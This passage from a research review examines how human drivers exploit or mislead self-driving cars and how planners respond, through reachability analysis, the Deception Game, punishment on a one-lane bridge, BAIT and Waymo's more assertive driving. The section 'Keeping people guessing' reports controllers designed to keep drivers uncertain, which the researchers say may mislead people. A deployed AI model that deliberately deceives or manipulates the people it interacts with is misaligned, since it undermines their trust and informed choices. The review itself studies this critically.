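If the car can't always tell that its model has failed, it needs a way to stay safe when the model is wrong. The usual method is *reachability analysis*, which Tian and colleagues also use to decide when their monitor must take over. It starts with a list of the positions in which two vehicles overlap and works backwards. A position joins the list if, whatever the car does next, the other driver has a move that leads to a position already on it. This step is repeated, and from any position that stays off the list, the car can avoid a collision even if the other driver is trying to cause one.

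In symbols, let g(x) be a safety margin, such as the gap between the vehicles, which is negative in a collision. The value V of a position is the smallest margin that will occur if the robot tries to keep the margin large and the other person tries to make it small:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over a of min over h of V(x′) }

where x′ is the next position. Positions with a negative value are unsafe. The planner can do what it likes elsewhere, and the monitor takes over only at the boundary.

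How much room this requires depends on which of the person's possible moves the analysis includes. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 10 metres. If a pedestrian in its path can only stand still or move away, the car can start braking when she is 10 metres ahead. If she might walk towards it at 2 m/s, she could cover another 4 metres in the two seconds it takes to stop, so the car has to start braking when she is 14 metres ahead. A car that allows for every physically possible move brakes early and often. Ruling out some moves makes it more efficient, but the guarantee then covers only people who never make those moves.

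### Belief as a state that people can push

An ordinary reachability analysis tracks only positions and speeds, but a person's actions also change the robot's belief during an encounter. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) treats that belief as part of the state and the person's actions as the controls that change it. This makes it possible to calculate which beliefs a person could lead the robot to, and how quickly.

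In the nudge example, under the fixed response model, two refusals raise the car's probability that the driver is assertive from 0.5 to above 0.9, whatever her true type. She can also keep the car uncertain by refusing whenever "defensive" is at least as probable as "assertive" and yielding otherwise. The probability of "defensive" then stays between 0.11 and 0.82, however often the car nudges.

A worst case in which people can do anything is therefore too pessimistic to be useful. Bajcsy and colleagues restrict the person to actions that are reasonably likely given her true goal, then calculate how long she could prevent the robot from becoming 90% confident of that goal. They applied this to a simulated car turning left across the path of an oncoming driver who might go straight or turn. The car briefly prepared for both possibilities, then committed to one. When it committed after a fixed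 third of a second, starting from an undecided belief, the smallest distance between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, which means they often collided. When it waited for the calculated worst-case time, the average was 0.55 metres. Preparing for both possibilities throughout gave 0.73 metres but left the car twice as far from its destination.

However, the restriction depends on the response model. The driving example excluded any action with a probability below 0.27. The experienced defensive driver refuses 70% of the time, but the fixed response model assumes that a defensive driver refuses only 10% of the time. The same rule would therefore exclude refusals, and the car would calculate that two nudges are always enough to recognise her.

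Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated how soon a robot could detect that its model doesn't apply. In a simulated bookshop, a robot that expected a person to walk to the door took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that she wasn't, even if she made it as obvious as possible. Detection took longest when she started in a cramped corner, where every available move was ambiguous. A driver's response to a nudge is similarly ambiguous, because she has only two reactions to choose from and both types of driver use both. In a third simulation, the person tried to hide which of two places she was heading for, and zigzagging worked best.

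Once researchers describe a robot's learning as a system that people can influence, they can also redesign it to resist that influence. *StROL* (2023) treats this redesign as a control problem and modifies the robot's learning rule to perform well with a range of suboptimal human inputs.

### The Deception Game

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include the robot's belief in the safety analysis. In their main example, a car approaches a person crossing the road and doesn't know whether she is on foot or on a Segway. She can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road if she is on foot, or up to 8 m/s in one direction if she is on a Segway. An ordinary analysis must either allow for both possibilities throughout or assume that the car's current belief will never change. Theirs accounts for the car continuing to learn as it approaches.

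The method ignores any type whose probability is below a threshold ε, and guards only against moves that the remaining types could make. It never rules a type out for good. If later observations lift the type's probability above ε, the car guards against it again, and the analysis allows for this in advance. With H(x, b) for the moves that the car currently guards against, the value becomes

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over a of min over h in H(x, b) of V(x′, b′) }

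The full version also requires the car to reach its destination. Because the person's move now changes both the position and the car's belief about her type, the worst-case opponent may first confuse the car and then exploit its confusion. The car has a reason to probe whenever it needs to know her type to stay safe. In one simulated encounter, the opponent alternated between typical pedestrian and Segway movements to hide her type. The car steered left, which drew her into a movement that identified her as a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the other side.

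From any state with a non-negative value, the car can reach its destination without a collision, whatever the person does. This guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which states that the person's next move always fits at least one type to which the car gives a probability of ε or more. If ε is zero, the car always guards against every type, and the hypothesis places no requirement on the car's inference.

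The researchers compared four policies in simulation: one that trusts the most likely type, one that drops unlikely types without planning for their return, one that guards against every type, and the Deception Game policy. They first ran 1,000 trials with ε = 0.2 on a small version of the crossing that a computer can solve accurately. They then broke the assumption by letting the person make moves that fitted types with a probability as low as 0.05.

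| Policy | Failures, assumption held | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Drop unlikely types | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Guard against every type | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the assumption held, the Deception Game policy never failed and was nearly as fast as the policy that relied on the most likely type. When the assumption did not hold, it did only slightly better than the policy that drops unlikely types.

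The larger version adds nine possible destinations for the person and has 18 dimensions, too many to solve exactly. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, training the car and its opponent against each other. In the next table, the number before each bracket is the percentage of 1,000 trials that ended in a collision or with the car off the road. The percentage in brackets also includes trials that ran out of time.

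| Simulated person | Trust the likeliest type | Drop unlikely types | Guard against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained deceiver, assumption enforced | 40.7 (40.7) | 31.2 (39.5) | 22.3 (84.6) | 5.7 (5.9) |
| Trained deceiver, assumption not enforced | 62.5 (62.5) | 51.3 (53.6) | 8.1 (84.4) | 36.4 (36.4) |
| Adversary that ignores the belief | 5.2 (5.2) | 1.5 (2.3) | 7.4 (81.2) | 1.0 (1.5) |
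| Noisily rational person | 10.3 (10.3) | 6.0 (14.5) | 5.2 (54.5) | 0.5 (0.7) |

An adversary causes far more failures by manipulating the car's belief than by attacking only in physical space. The car that assumes the most likely type is correct failed in 5.2% of trials against an adversary that ignored the car's belief and in 40.7% against one that manipulated that belief within the assumed limits.

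The second row is the most important for judging the method. When the trained deceiver was free to break the assumption, the Deception Game policy failed in 36.4% of trials, while the policy that guards against every type failed in 8.1%. But the more cautious policy completed only 15.6% of its trials, compared with 63.6% for the Deception Game policy. The choice between them depends on how much worse a collision is than a car that stops in the road, and a 36.4% failure rate is terrible when the other party is a pedestrian. Even the cautious policy failed sometimes, although its exact version never did in the small problem. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't carry over to solutions approximated by reinforcement learning.

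Ordinary people would rarely behave like this opponent, who wants a collision. The drivers in the economic models of deception lie to save a few seconds and would lose by crashing. The noisily rational person is closer to those drivers, and the Deception Game policy had the best results of the four with her. It also coped with a misleading start in a single example. The car gave a 92% probability to the person not crossing and ignored every other destination. She crossed, at one point with a move that broke the car's assumption, and the car adjusted in time. The cars that trusted the most likely type or dropped unlikely ones hit her, and the car that guarded against everything stopped and never got through.

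A driver can also break the assumption without trying to mislead the car. Suppose the designers of the nudging car list sudden hard braking as something that only defensive drivers do, and set ε at 0.05. Under the fixed response model, two refusals lower the probability of "defensive" to 0.015, so the car stops guarding against hard braking. If an experienced defensive driver then brakes hard for a dog, she breaks the assumption. After three refusals, she would have to yield three times before the car took her real type into account again. The method protects the car more reliably from a deceiver who works within its response model than from an honest driver whose behavior doesn't fit that model.

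### Certifying a robot whose inference sometimes fails

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), a direct successor, drops the requirement that inference always works and measures how often the whole system fails. Hu simulated 20,000 encounters from the 18-dimensional crossing, again with a trained deceiver, and counted 438 failures. Hu then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that can bound the true failure rate from such a count, to certify that at least 97.34% of encounters would be safe, with a one in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong.

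Most of the failures came from breakdowns in the car's inference. Inference broke down in 475 of the 20,000 encounters, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the other 19,525. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether inference would break down, and certified the system only for situations that the classifier accepted. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The classifier rejected just under 5% of starting situations, in which the car has to hand control back to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter.

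This is a sensible division of labour, but it needs a reliable warning that inference is about to fail. In simulation, Hu could label a million examples because the car's predictions could be checked against the opponent's actual moves. A company could do the same with recordings of real drivers. The recordings would show when drivers made moves the car had ruled out, which is enough for safety, but not whether the car had inferred the driver's type correctly.

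The certificate also holds only for encounters like those in the simulation, with the same fixed opponent. Hu argues that a less aggressive person would usually cause fewer failures, which seems reasonable for a single encounter. But the proof assumes that the car's actions do not change how encounters unfold, and Hu notes that this may not hold when the car strongly influences the other person. Drivers who learn from the car over months would gradually invalidate the certificate. Hu suggests extending it with newer forms of conformal prediction, two from 2025, that allow for such shifts.

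None of these methods has been tested against a person trying to mislead it. The closest test in the 2023 work replayed a recorded human driver from Waymo's data at one intersection, using a version of the method that derives its beliefs from 64 paths predicted by a neural network. The car got through the intersection, as it did with both comparison planners, but a recorded driver can't adapt to the car or deceive it.

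## Making exploitation less rewarding

Monitors and worst-case planning limit the harm a driver can do by exploiting or misleading the car, but they don't reduce what she gains from it. A designer can reduce that gain too. If a defensive driver no longer saves time by refusing to yield, she should start yielding again, and her reactions should again reveal something about her type. Payments do this for questionnaires by making honest answers the most profitable, and a robot can make deception less rewarding by reacting slowly. Neither helps much on the road, where nobody pays drivers for honest reactions and they benefit from exploitation within seconds. Researchers have instead tried punishing drivers and making the car harder to predict, while Waymo has made its cars more assertive.

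These remedies can easily look more effective than they are, because the simplest thing to measure is how often people yield. Getting more people to yield gives the car more information about them only if defensive and assertive drivers now react more differently from each other.

### Punishment on a one-lane bridge

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, built an online game around a bridge with room for one car. The participant's car starts at one end and a self-driving car at the other. One always starts noticeably closer, which gives it the right of way. Participants, all from the United States, played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. They earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

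For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car was always cautious. It waited when it was further from the bridge. When it was closer, it set off but backed up if the other car drove onto the bridge. The researchers counted a round as bullying if the participant forced the car back and finished first when the car had the right of way, or blocked it until the 26-second time limit.

The 37 people in the treated group met the same cautious car until they bullied it. In the next round it switched to a punishing mode, in which it drove to the bridge and crept across, blocking the way until the participant could earn no more than two cents. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car was cautious again in the following round. Game theorists call this tit-for-tat.

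The punishment comes from a modified Stackelberg model. The car picks the policy π that solves

maximise V_R(π, m(π)) subject to V_H(π, m(π)) ≤ K

where m(π) is the person's best response, V_R and V_H are the expected payoffs of the robot and the human, and K is a cap on what the human can earn. Without the cap, the car does best by always crossing first, even when it has no right to. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, which would also leave the car stuck there. With K at two cents, the car blocks the bridge for 18 seconds and then moves on. Cooper and colleagues computed this policy for a simplified bridge with only four positions per car. Even that required a decision tree with 2.6 million nodes, and they say the algorithm would have to become much more efficient to handle finer detail.

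In the simplified game, a person earns about 12 cents for crossing first and about 10 for crossing second. Bullying therefore gains her two cents, but the punishment costs her eight or ten in the next round.

About 15% of each group never bullied the car. In the control group, all 16 people who bullied it once did so again. In the treated group, 14 of the 31 who bullied it stopped after the first time (p = 0.0016). The other 17 tried again, though most gave up after a few rounds. One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round".

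The control group is also good evidence that people learn to exploit a car. They usually needed a few rounds to discover that it would back up, and then tended to take advantage of it at every opportunity. Most knew that this was unfair: only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's driving fair. In the treated group, 73% called their own driving fair and 85% the car's, so people did not seem to hold the punishment against it. (Most of these percentages don't match a whole number of people in groups of 18 and 37, so the ratings probably come from slightly different samples.)

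The car also honked its horn while someone was bullying it and throughout a punishing round. According to Cooper and colleagues, people who encountered the car without the horn did not understand why it was behaving that way. The experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment, although participants' comments afterwards were mostly about the punishment.

### Recognition, mistakes and blocked roads

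In the game, a participant who bullied a car always met it again a moment later. On a real road, she might never meet it again, or it might not recognise her. The punishment costs her nine cents on average, so bullying to gain two cents becomes profitable again once the chance of meeting a car that has a record of the bullying falls below about 22%. A fleet that shared its records could keep that chance higher, but sharing would also make deception more worthwhile.

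The game also made it obvious who had the right of way. Two drivers who reach a four-way stop half a second apart can disagree in good faith about who was first, and a driver who was looking at her phone may not know she did anything wrong. Under tit-for-tat, the car still gives her the full penalty. If she then refuses to give way on the bridge until time runs out because she thinks the car is at fault, that also counts as bullying under the researchers' definition, and the car punishes her again.

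The nudge is an even harder case. A driver already in the lane normally has the right of way over a car merging into it, so she breaks no rule by holding her speed, and a car that punished her for doing so would be bullying her.

Finally, the punishment works by obstructing traffic on purpose. In a game with two cars, the 18-second delay affects only the participant and the self-driving car. On a busy street, it would also hold up everyone behind them, and cities seem unlikely to tolerate robotaxis that do this to punish a driver.

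### Why more yielding can mean less information

Even where punishment works, the car may learn very little about the driver from it. In the nudge example, experienced defensive drivers yield 30% of the time and experienced assertive ones 10%. In the exponential response model, these rates mean that a defensive driver values holding speed 0.85 units more than yielding, and an assertive driver values it 2.2 units more. A punishment lowers the value of holding speed by the same amount for both. The table shows the effect on a single nudge, assuming the car knows the correct yield rates and starts undecided between the two types.

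| What the driver faces | Defensive drivers yield | Assertive drivers yield | Information about type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car retreats, no penalty | 30% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Car retreats, penalty of 1.5 units | 66% | 33% | 0.08 bits |
| Car retreats, penalty of 5 units | 98% | 94% | 0.01 bits |
| Car retreats half the time, no penalty | 66% | 14% | 0.22 bits |
| Car keeps coming, no penalty | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |

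A moderate penalty helps a little. It also lets a car using the fixed response model classify both types of driver correctly in the long run, because defensive drivers now yield more than 58% of the time and assertive ones less. A heavy penalty makes nearly everyone yield, so the car can learn almost nothing about a driver from a yield. With the fixed response model, it would conclude that everyone is defensive, which is the opposite of its original mistake.

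No penalty of this kind gets close to the 0.40 bits that a nudge gives with drivers who have never met the car. Those drivers respond differently because defensive ones worry much more about a collision. Once both types know that the car will retreat, that worry no longer affects their decision. A fine for refusing doesn't restore its effect, but changing what they expect the car to do does, as in the last two rows.

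The bridge experiment suggests the same trade-off, though it doesn't test any of this because the car didn't estimate what kind of driver it was facing. The cautious car let people show over 20 rounds whether they would take advantage of it, and a few never did. With the punishing car, someone who respects the right of way out of courtesy looks the same as someone avoiding an 18-second wait.

### Keeping people guessing

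A driver can exploit a robot's habit only if she can predict it. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) therefore tries to make the robot harder to predict. The paper, which first reported the 36 encounters with one car, proposes three changes to the Stackelberg model behind that car.

The simplest is to add random noise to the robot's movements, within limits that should prevent a collision. Another is to reward the robot for following paths unlike those it has taken before. The most elaborate change concerns what the person believes. The robot assumes that she is trying to work out what it wants, for example whether it really cares about avoiding a collision, and that she updates her belief after every encounter. It then maximises

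task reward + λ · H(b_H)

where b_H is her predicted belief about the robot at the next encounter, H is its entropy, and λ sets how much her uncertainty counts. This is the 2016 method turned around, since the car now acts to increase the driver's uncertainty instead of reducing its own. The researchers say openly that such robots may "mislead" people, so here it is the robot that deceives.

They tested four controllers, the original and the three variants, on five kinds of simulated driver. Two kinds imitated real participants from the earlier study, one from their first four highway encounters and one from their last four. Of the other three, one gave the best response to the car's plan, one expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three encounters, and one tried to infer whether the car would move out of the way. Each pairing ran for 100 encounters. With all five kinds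 of driver, the variant that targets beliefs held the driver back significantly more than the original or the noisy variant.

The only real people who interacted with this variant were the 11 participants in the drone study, where it backed away less than the Stackelberg drone did. Sagheb and colleagues call this variant One-Step in their later paper.

Noise alone had little effect in the driving study, which makes sense because a driver can still count on a car that wobbles but always backs off. The driver needs to be unsure whether the car will back off.

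This kind of uncertainty looks better for inference than punishment does. Entropy is highest when the driver thinks a retreat and a completed merge are equally likely. If she weighs the two outcomes by their probability, this is the fourth row of the table. The defensive driver again fears a collision enough to yield 66% of the time, the assertive one still mostly refuses, and a nudge gives 0.22 bits of information. Even the fixed response model would classify both drivers correctly.

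That calculation assumes that all drivers are equally unsure. In practice, a driver who has just seen the car retreat will probably expect it to retreat again, while one who has just had to brake for it will not. To interpret a driver's reaction, the car therefore has to work out what she currently expects, which its erratic behavior makes harder. It also has to complete some merges when drivers would rather not let it in, or they will learn that it won't follow through. None of these studies measured what the robot learned about people.

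### How BAIT balances influence against trust

People don't like it when a car keeps them guessing, and Mun and colleagues designed BAIT to reduce that problem. It starts from the two-speed model of the person, in which her strategy z changes quickly and her expectation φ changes slowly. In BAIT, z is mainly how she weighs making progress against avoiding a collision. φ runs from 0, if she is sure the car is assertive, to 1, if she is sure it is defensive and will yield.

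The car tracks both with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses and gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what happens. BAIT's filter has two layers, with 20 guesses about φ in the upper layer and 50 guesses about z under each of them in the lower layer. Between observations, φ drifts slowly, while z moves halfway towards the strategy that φ implies, plus some noise. For example, if she thinks the car will yield, z moves towards pushing ahead.

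The filter then weights the guesses about z by how well they explain her last five actions, with the most recent counting most. It also updates φ from those actions, but they are only indirect evidence because φ affects her actions only through z. The filter therefore also uses the geometry of the encounter, such as the gap between the cars and how fast it is closing. If the robot has just cut in firmly, the filter assumes she has concluded that it won't yield. It uses this evidence only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the robot is in front.

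To choose a movement, the car samples 100 possible action sequences, each five seconds long, and predicts how each would change φ and z. It discards any that look too likely to cause a collision or fail at the merge. When the cars are close enough to interact, it also scores what remains by

w · C_influence + (1 − w) · C_trust

C_influence = 0.8 · (1 − H)² + 0.2 · φ²

C_trust = 0.9 · H² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)²

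H measures how unsure she is whether the car will yield. It is 1 when φ is 0.5, and 0 when she is certain either way. When w is 1, the car aims for a φ of about one third, where she is unsure but thinks it probably won't yield. When w is 0, it aims for a φ of 1, where she is certain that it will.

"Trust" in this formula therefore means that she can count on the car to give way, and defensive drivers learn to refuse because they expect exactly that. BAIT-adapt switches between the two settings from one encounter to the next. It uses the influence setting if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7. Otherwise it uses the trust setting.

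BAIT has no variable for a driver's type. Two drivers with the same expectations of the car always drift towards the same strategy, so the model can't represent one as lastingly more defensive than the other. It can estimate a driver's expectations, which a probing car needs, but inferring her driving style would require another variable.

### A simulated driver who punishes predictability

In simulation, Mun and colleagues ran 30 trials of 20 merges each and measured how far the human driver got, where less progress meant that she had yielded. She covered 1,957.66 units of distance under BAIT's trust setting and 1,533.74 under its influence setting, about 22% less. The ordinary Stackelberg car lost its influence over her, but one with a reward for keeping her uncertain did about as well as BAIT's influence setting. BAIT-adapt fell between the two BAIT settings.

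The most important result for Waymo's approach comes from a variant that was assertive but easy to predict. Like the trust setting, it rewarded the car for making the driver certain, but the reward was higher when she was certain that the car would not yield. She covered 1,962.64 units, so this car did no better than the yielding one. Mun and colleagues conclude that influence depends on unpredictability and hardly at all on whether people see the car as assertive.

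However, their simulated driver follows rules that almost guarantee this. She becomes cautious when she is very unsure about the car. Once she has been fairly sure for six time steps in a row, she switches at once to aggressive driving, regardless of what she is sure of. She therefore pushes ahead just as hard when she is certain that the car will keep coming as when she is certain that it will stop. The researchers based these rules on earlier findings that people exploit predictable robots, but those robots were predictable in ways that people could get around. A real driver facing a car that reliably completes its merges would presumably brake.

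The variant may not have been very assertive either. If it used the same weights as the trust setting, its penalty was only 0.1 when she was certain that it would yield, compared with 0.925 when φ was 0.5. To convince her that it would not yield, it would have had to pass through those higher penalties, and a planner that looks five seconds ahead has little reason to do that.

### How drivers rated BAIT

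Thirty people then drove against three versions of BAIT in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, for 20 merges each. They made the most progress against the trust version, and that progress increased over the encounters. BAIT-adapt limited their progress significantly more than the trust version did (p < 0.01), and about as much as the influence version did (p = 0.811).

They also rated each car on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the medians.

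| Version | Trust | Comfort | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust setting | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| BAIT-adapt | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence setting | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People trusted BAIT-adapt, which switches the car between the influence and trust settings, significantly more than the influence version (p = 0.0128), which is the paper's main claim. But their median trust rating for BAIT-adapt was 3, still below the middle of the scale, and they found it harder to anticipate than the trust version (a median of 4 against 6).

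The ratings also don't show what people disliked. The trust version was the most predictable car and also gave way most, and drivers may simply like cars that let them through. The assertive but predictable variant could have separated the effects of predictability and giving way, but no real person drove against it or against the earlier methods that BAIT is meant to improve on. Mun and colleagues used the influence version as a stand-in for those methods because it had about the same effect on simulated drivers' progress, but that doesn't show that it would feel the same to drive beside.

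This study comes closer than most to checking a robot's beliefs about real people. The average squared error in φ was 0.02 with the trust version and 0.05 with the influence version, so if anything the filter did worse when the car was unpredictable. In simulation, the influence version had a slightly larger error in φ but a smaller one in z.

Nobody knows what the 30 drivers really expected, so Mun and colleagues reconstructed it afterwards by searching for the values of φ and z that best explained each recorded drive. Since actions alone can't settle those values, the search also favoured a z close to the value BAIT derives from φ, and a φ close to BAIT's own geometric estimate. The "true" values came partly from the assumptions they were supposed to test, so the low errors partly reflect the model's agreement with itself. A fairer test is how well the filter predicted where drivers would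 go, which doesn't require reconstructed values. The filter's prediction errors were small over a single step and similar for all three versions, so unpredictability at least didn't make people's immediate movements harder to predict.

The team also ran BAIT-adapt on a small electric vehicle, a Polaris GEM, which merged in front of a similar vehicle with a human driver. BAIT-adapt planned in real time and completed the merge in repeated encounters, and the driver consistently yielded. This shows that the software can run on a real vehicle with very accurate satellite positioning. The team had no other controller for comparison, so the test doesn't show that the driver would have stopped yielding to a car with a simpler controller.

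### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has made its cars more assertive, and its stated reasons are almost the opposite of BAIT's. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported on a San Francisco Chronicle interview with David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo. Margines said that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it blends in and does what people expect of other drivers. Waymo's engineers had been trying out assertive behaviour, such as starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has almost cleared the road, so that passengers would arrive a bit faster. Margines also said that Waymo's data showed the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen those data.

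Six months later, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Chris Ludwick, another product director, told Bindley that greater assertiveness was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get around it, and Waymo's cars now do too.

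Neither executive mentioned stopping people from taking advantage of the cars. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being used, but the company didn't give that as its explanation. Neither article has any figures on whether other drivers now push in front of Waymos less often. The company told Bindley that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of this change.

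If the change works on other drivers, it should help inference more than the other remedies, because a driver who expects the car to keep coming is in the last row of the table, where a nudge gives the full 0.40 bits and the fixed response model is correct again. Margines may also be talking about different people than Mun and colleagues are. Someone who encounters a Waymo for the first time benefits if it drives like everyone else, while BAIT concerns a driver who has encountered the same car many times and knows its limits.

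Those limits are the weak point of assertive driving. Even a car that stops giving up its turn must avoid collisions, so a driver who pulls out right in front of it will still get through. The Austin woman who goes ahead of Waymos relies on this. Assertiveness probably removes the gains from just holding speed or creeping forward, but not the gains from moves that take some nerve. The drivers who still refuse to yield would then be mostly assertive, as the fixed response model assumes.

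People also take time to learn that the cars have changed. InsideEVs quotes other Austin residents who think the cars have become more aggressive, so drivers in the same city already disagree about what a Waymo will do. Until they adjust their expectations, some will pull out in front of a car that no longer waits for them, and a driver who refuses to yield may just not know about the latest software.

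Regulators may decide how assertively such cars can drive. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its software over how it handled closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control. Those faults are different from taking the right of way too aggressively, but a company in that position has less room to experiment with more assertive driving.
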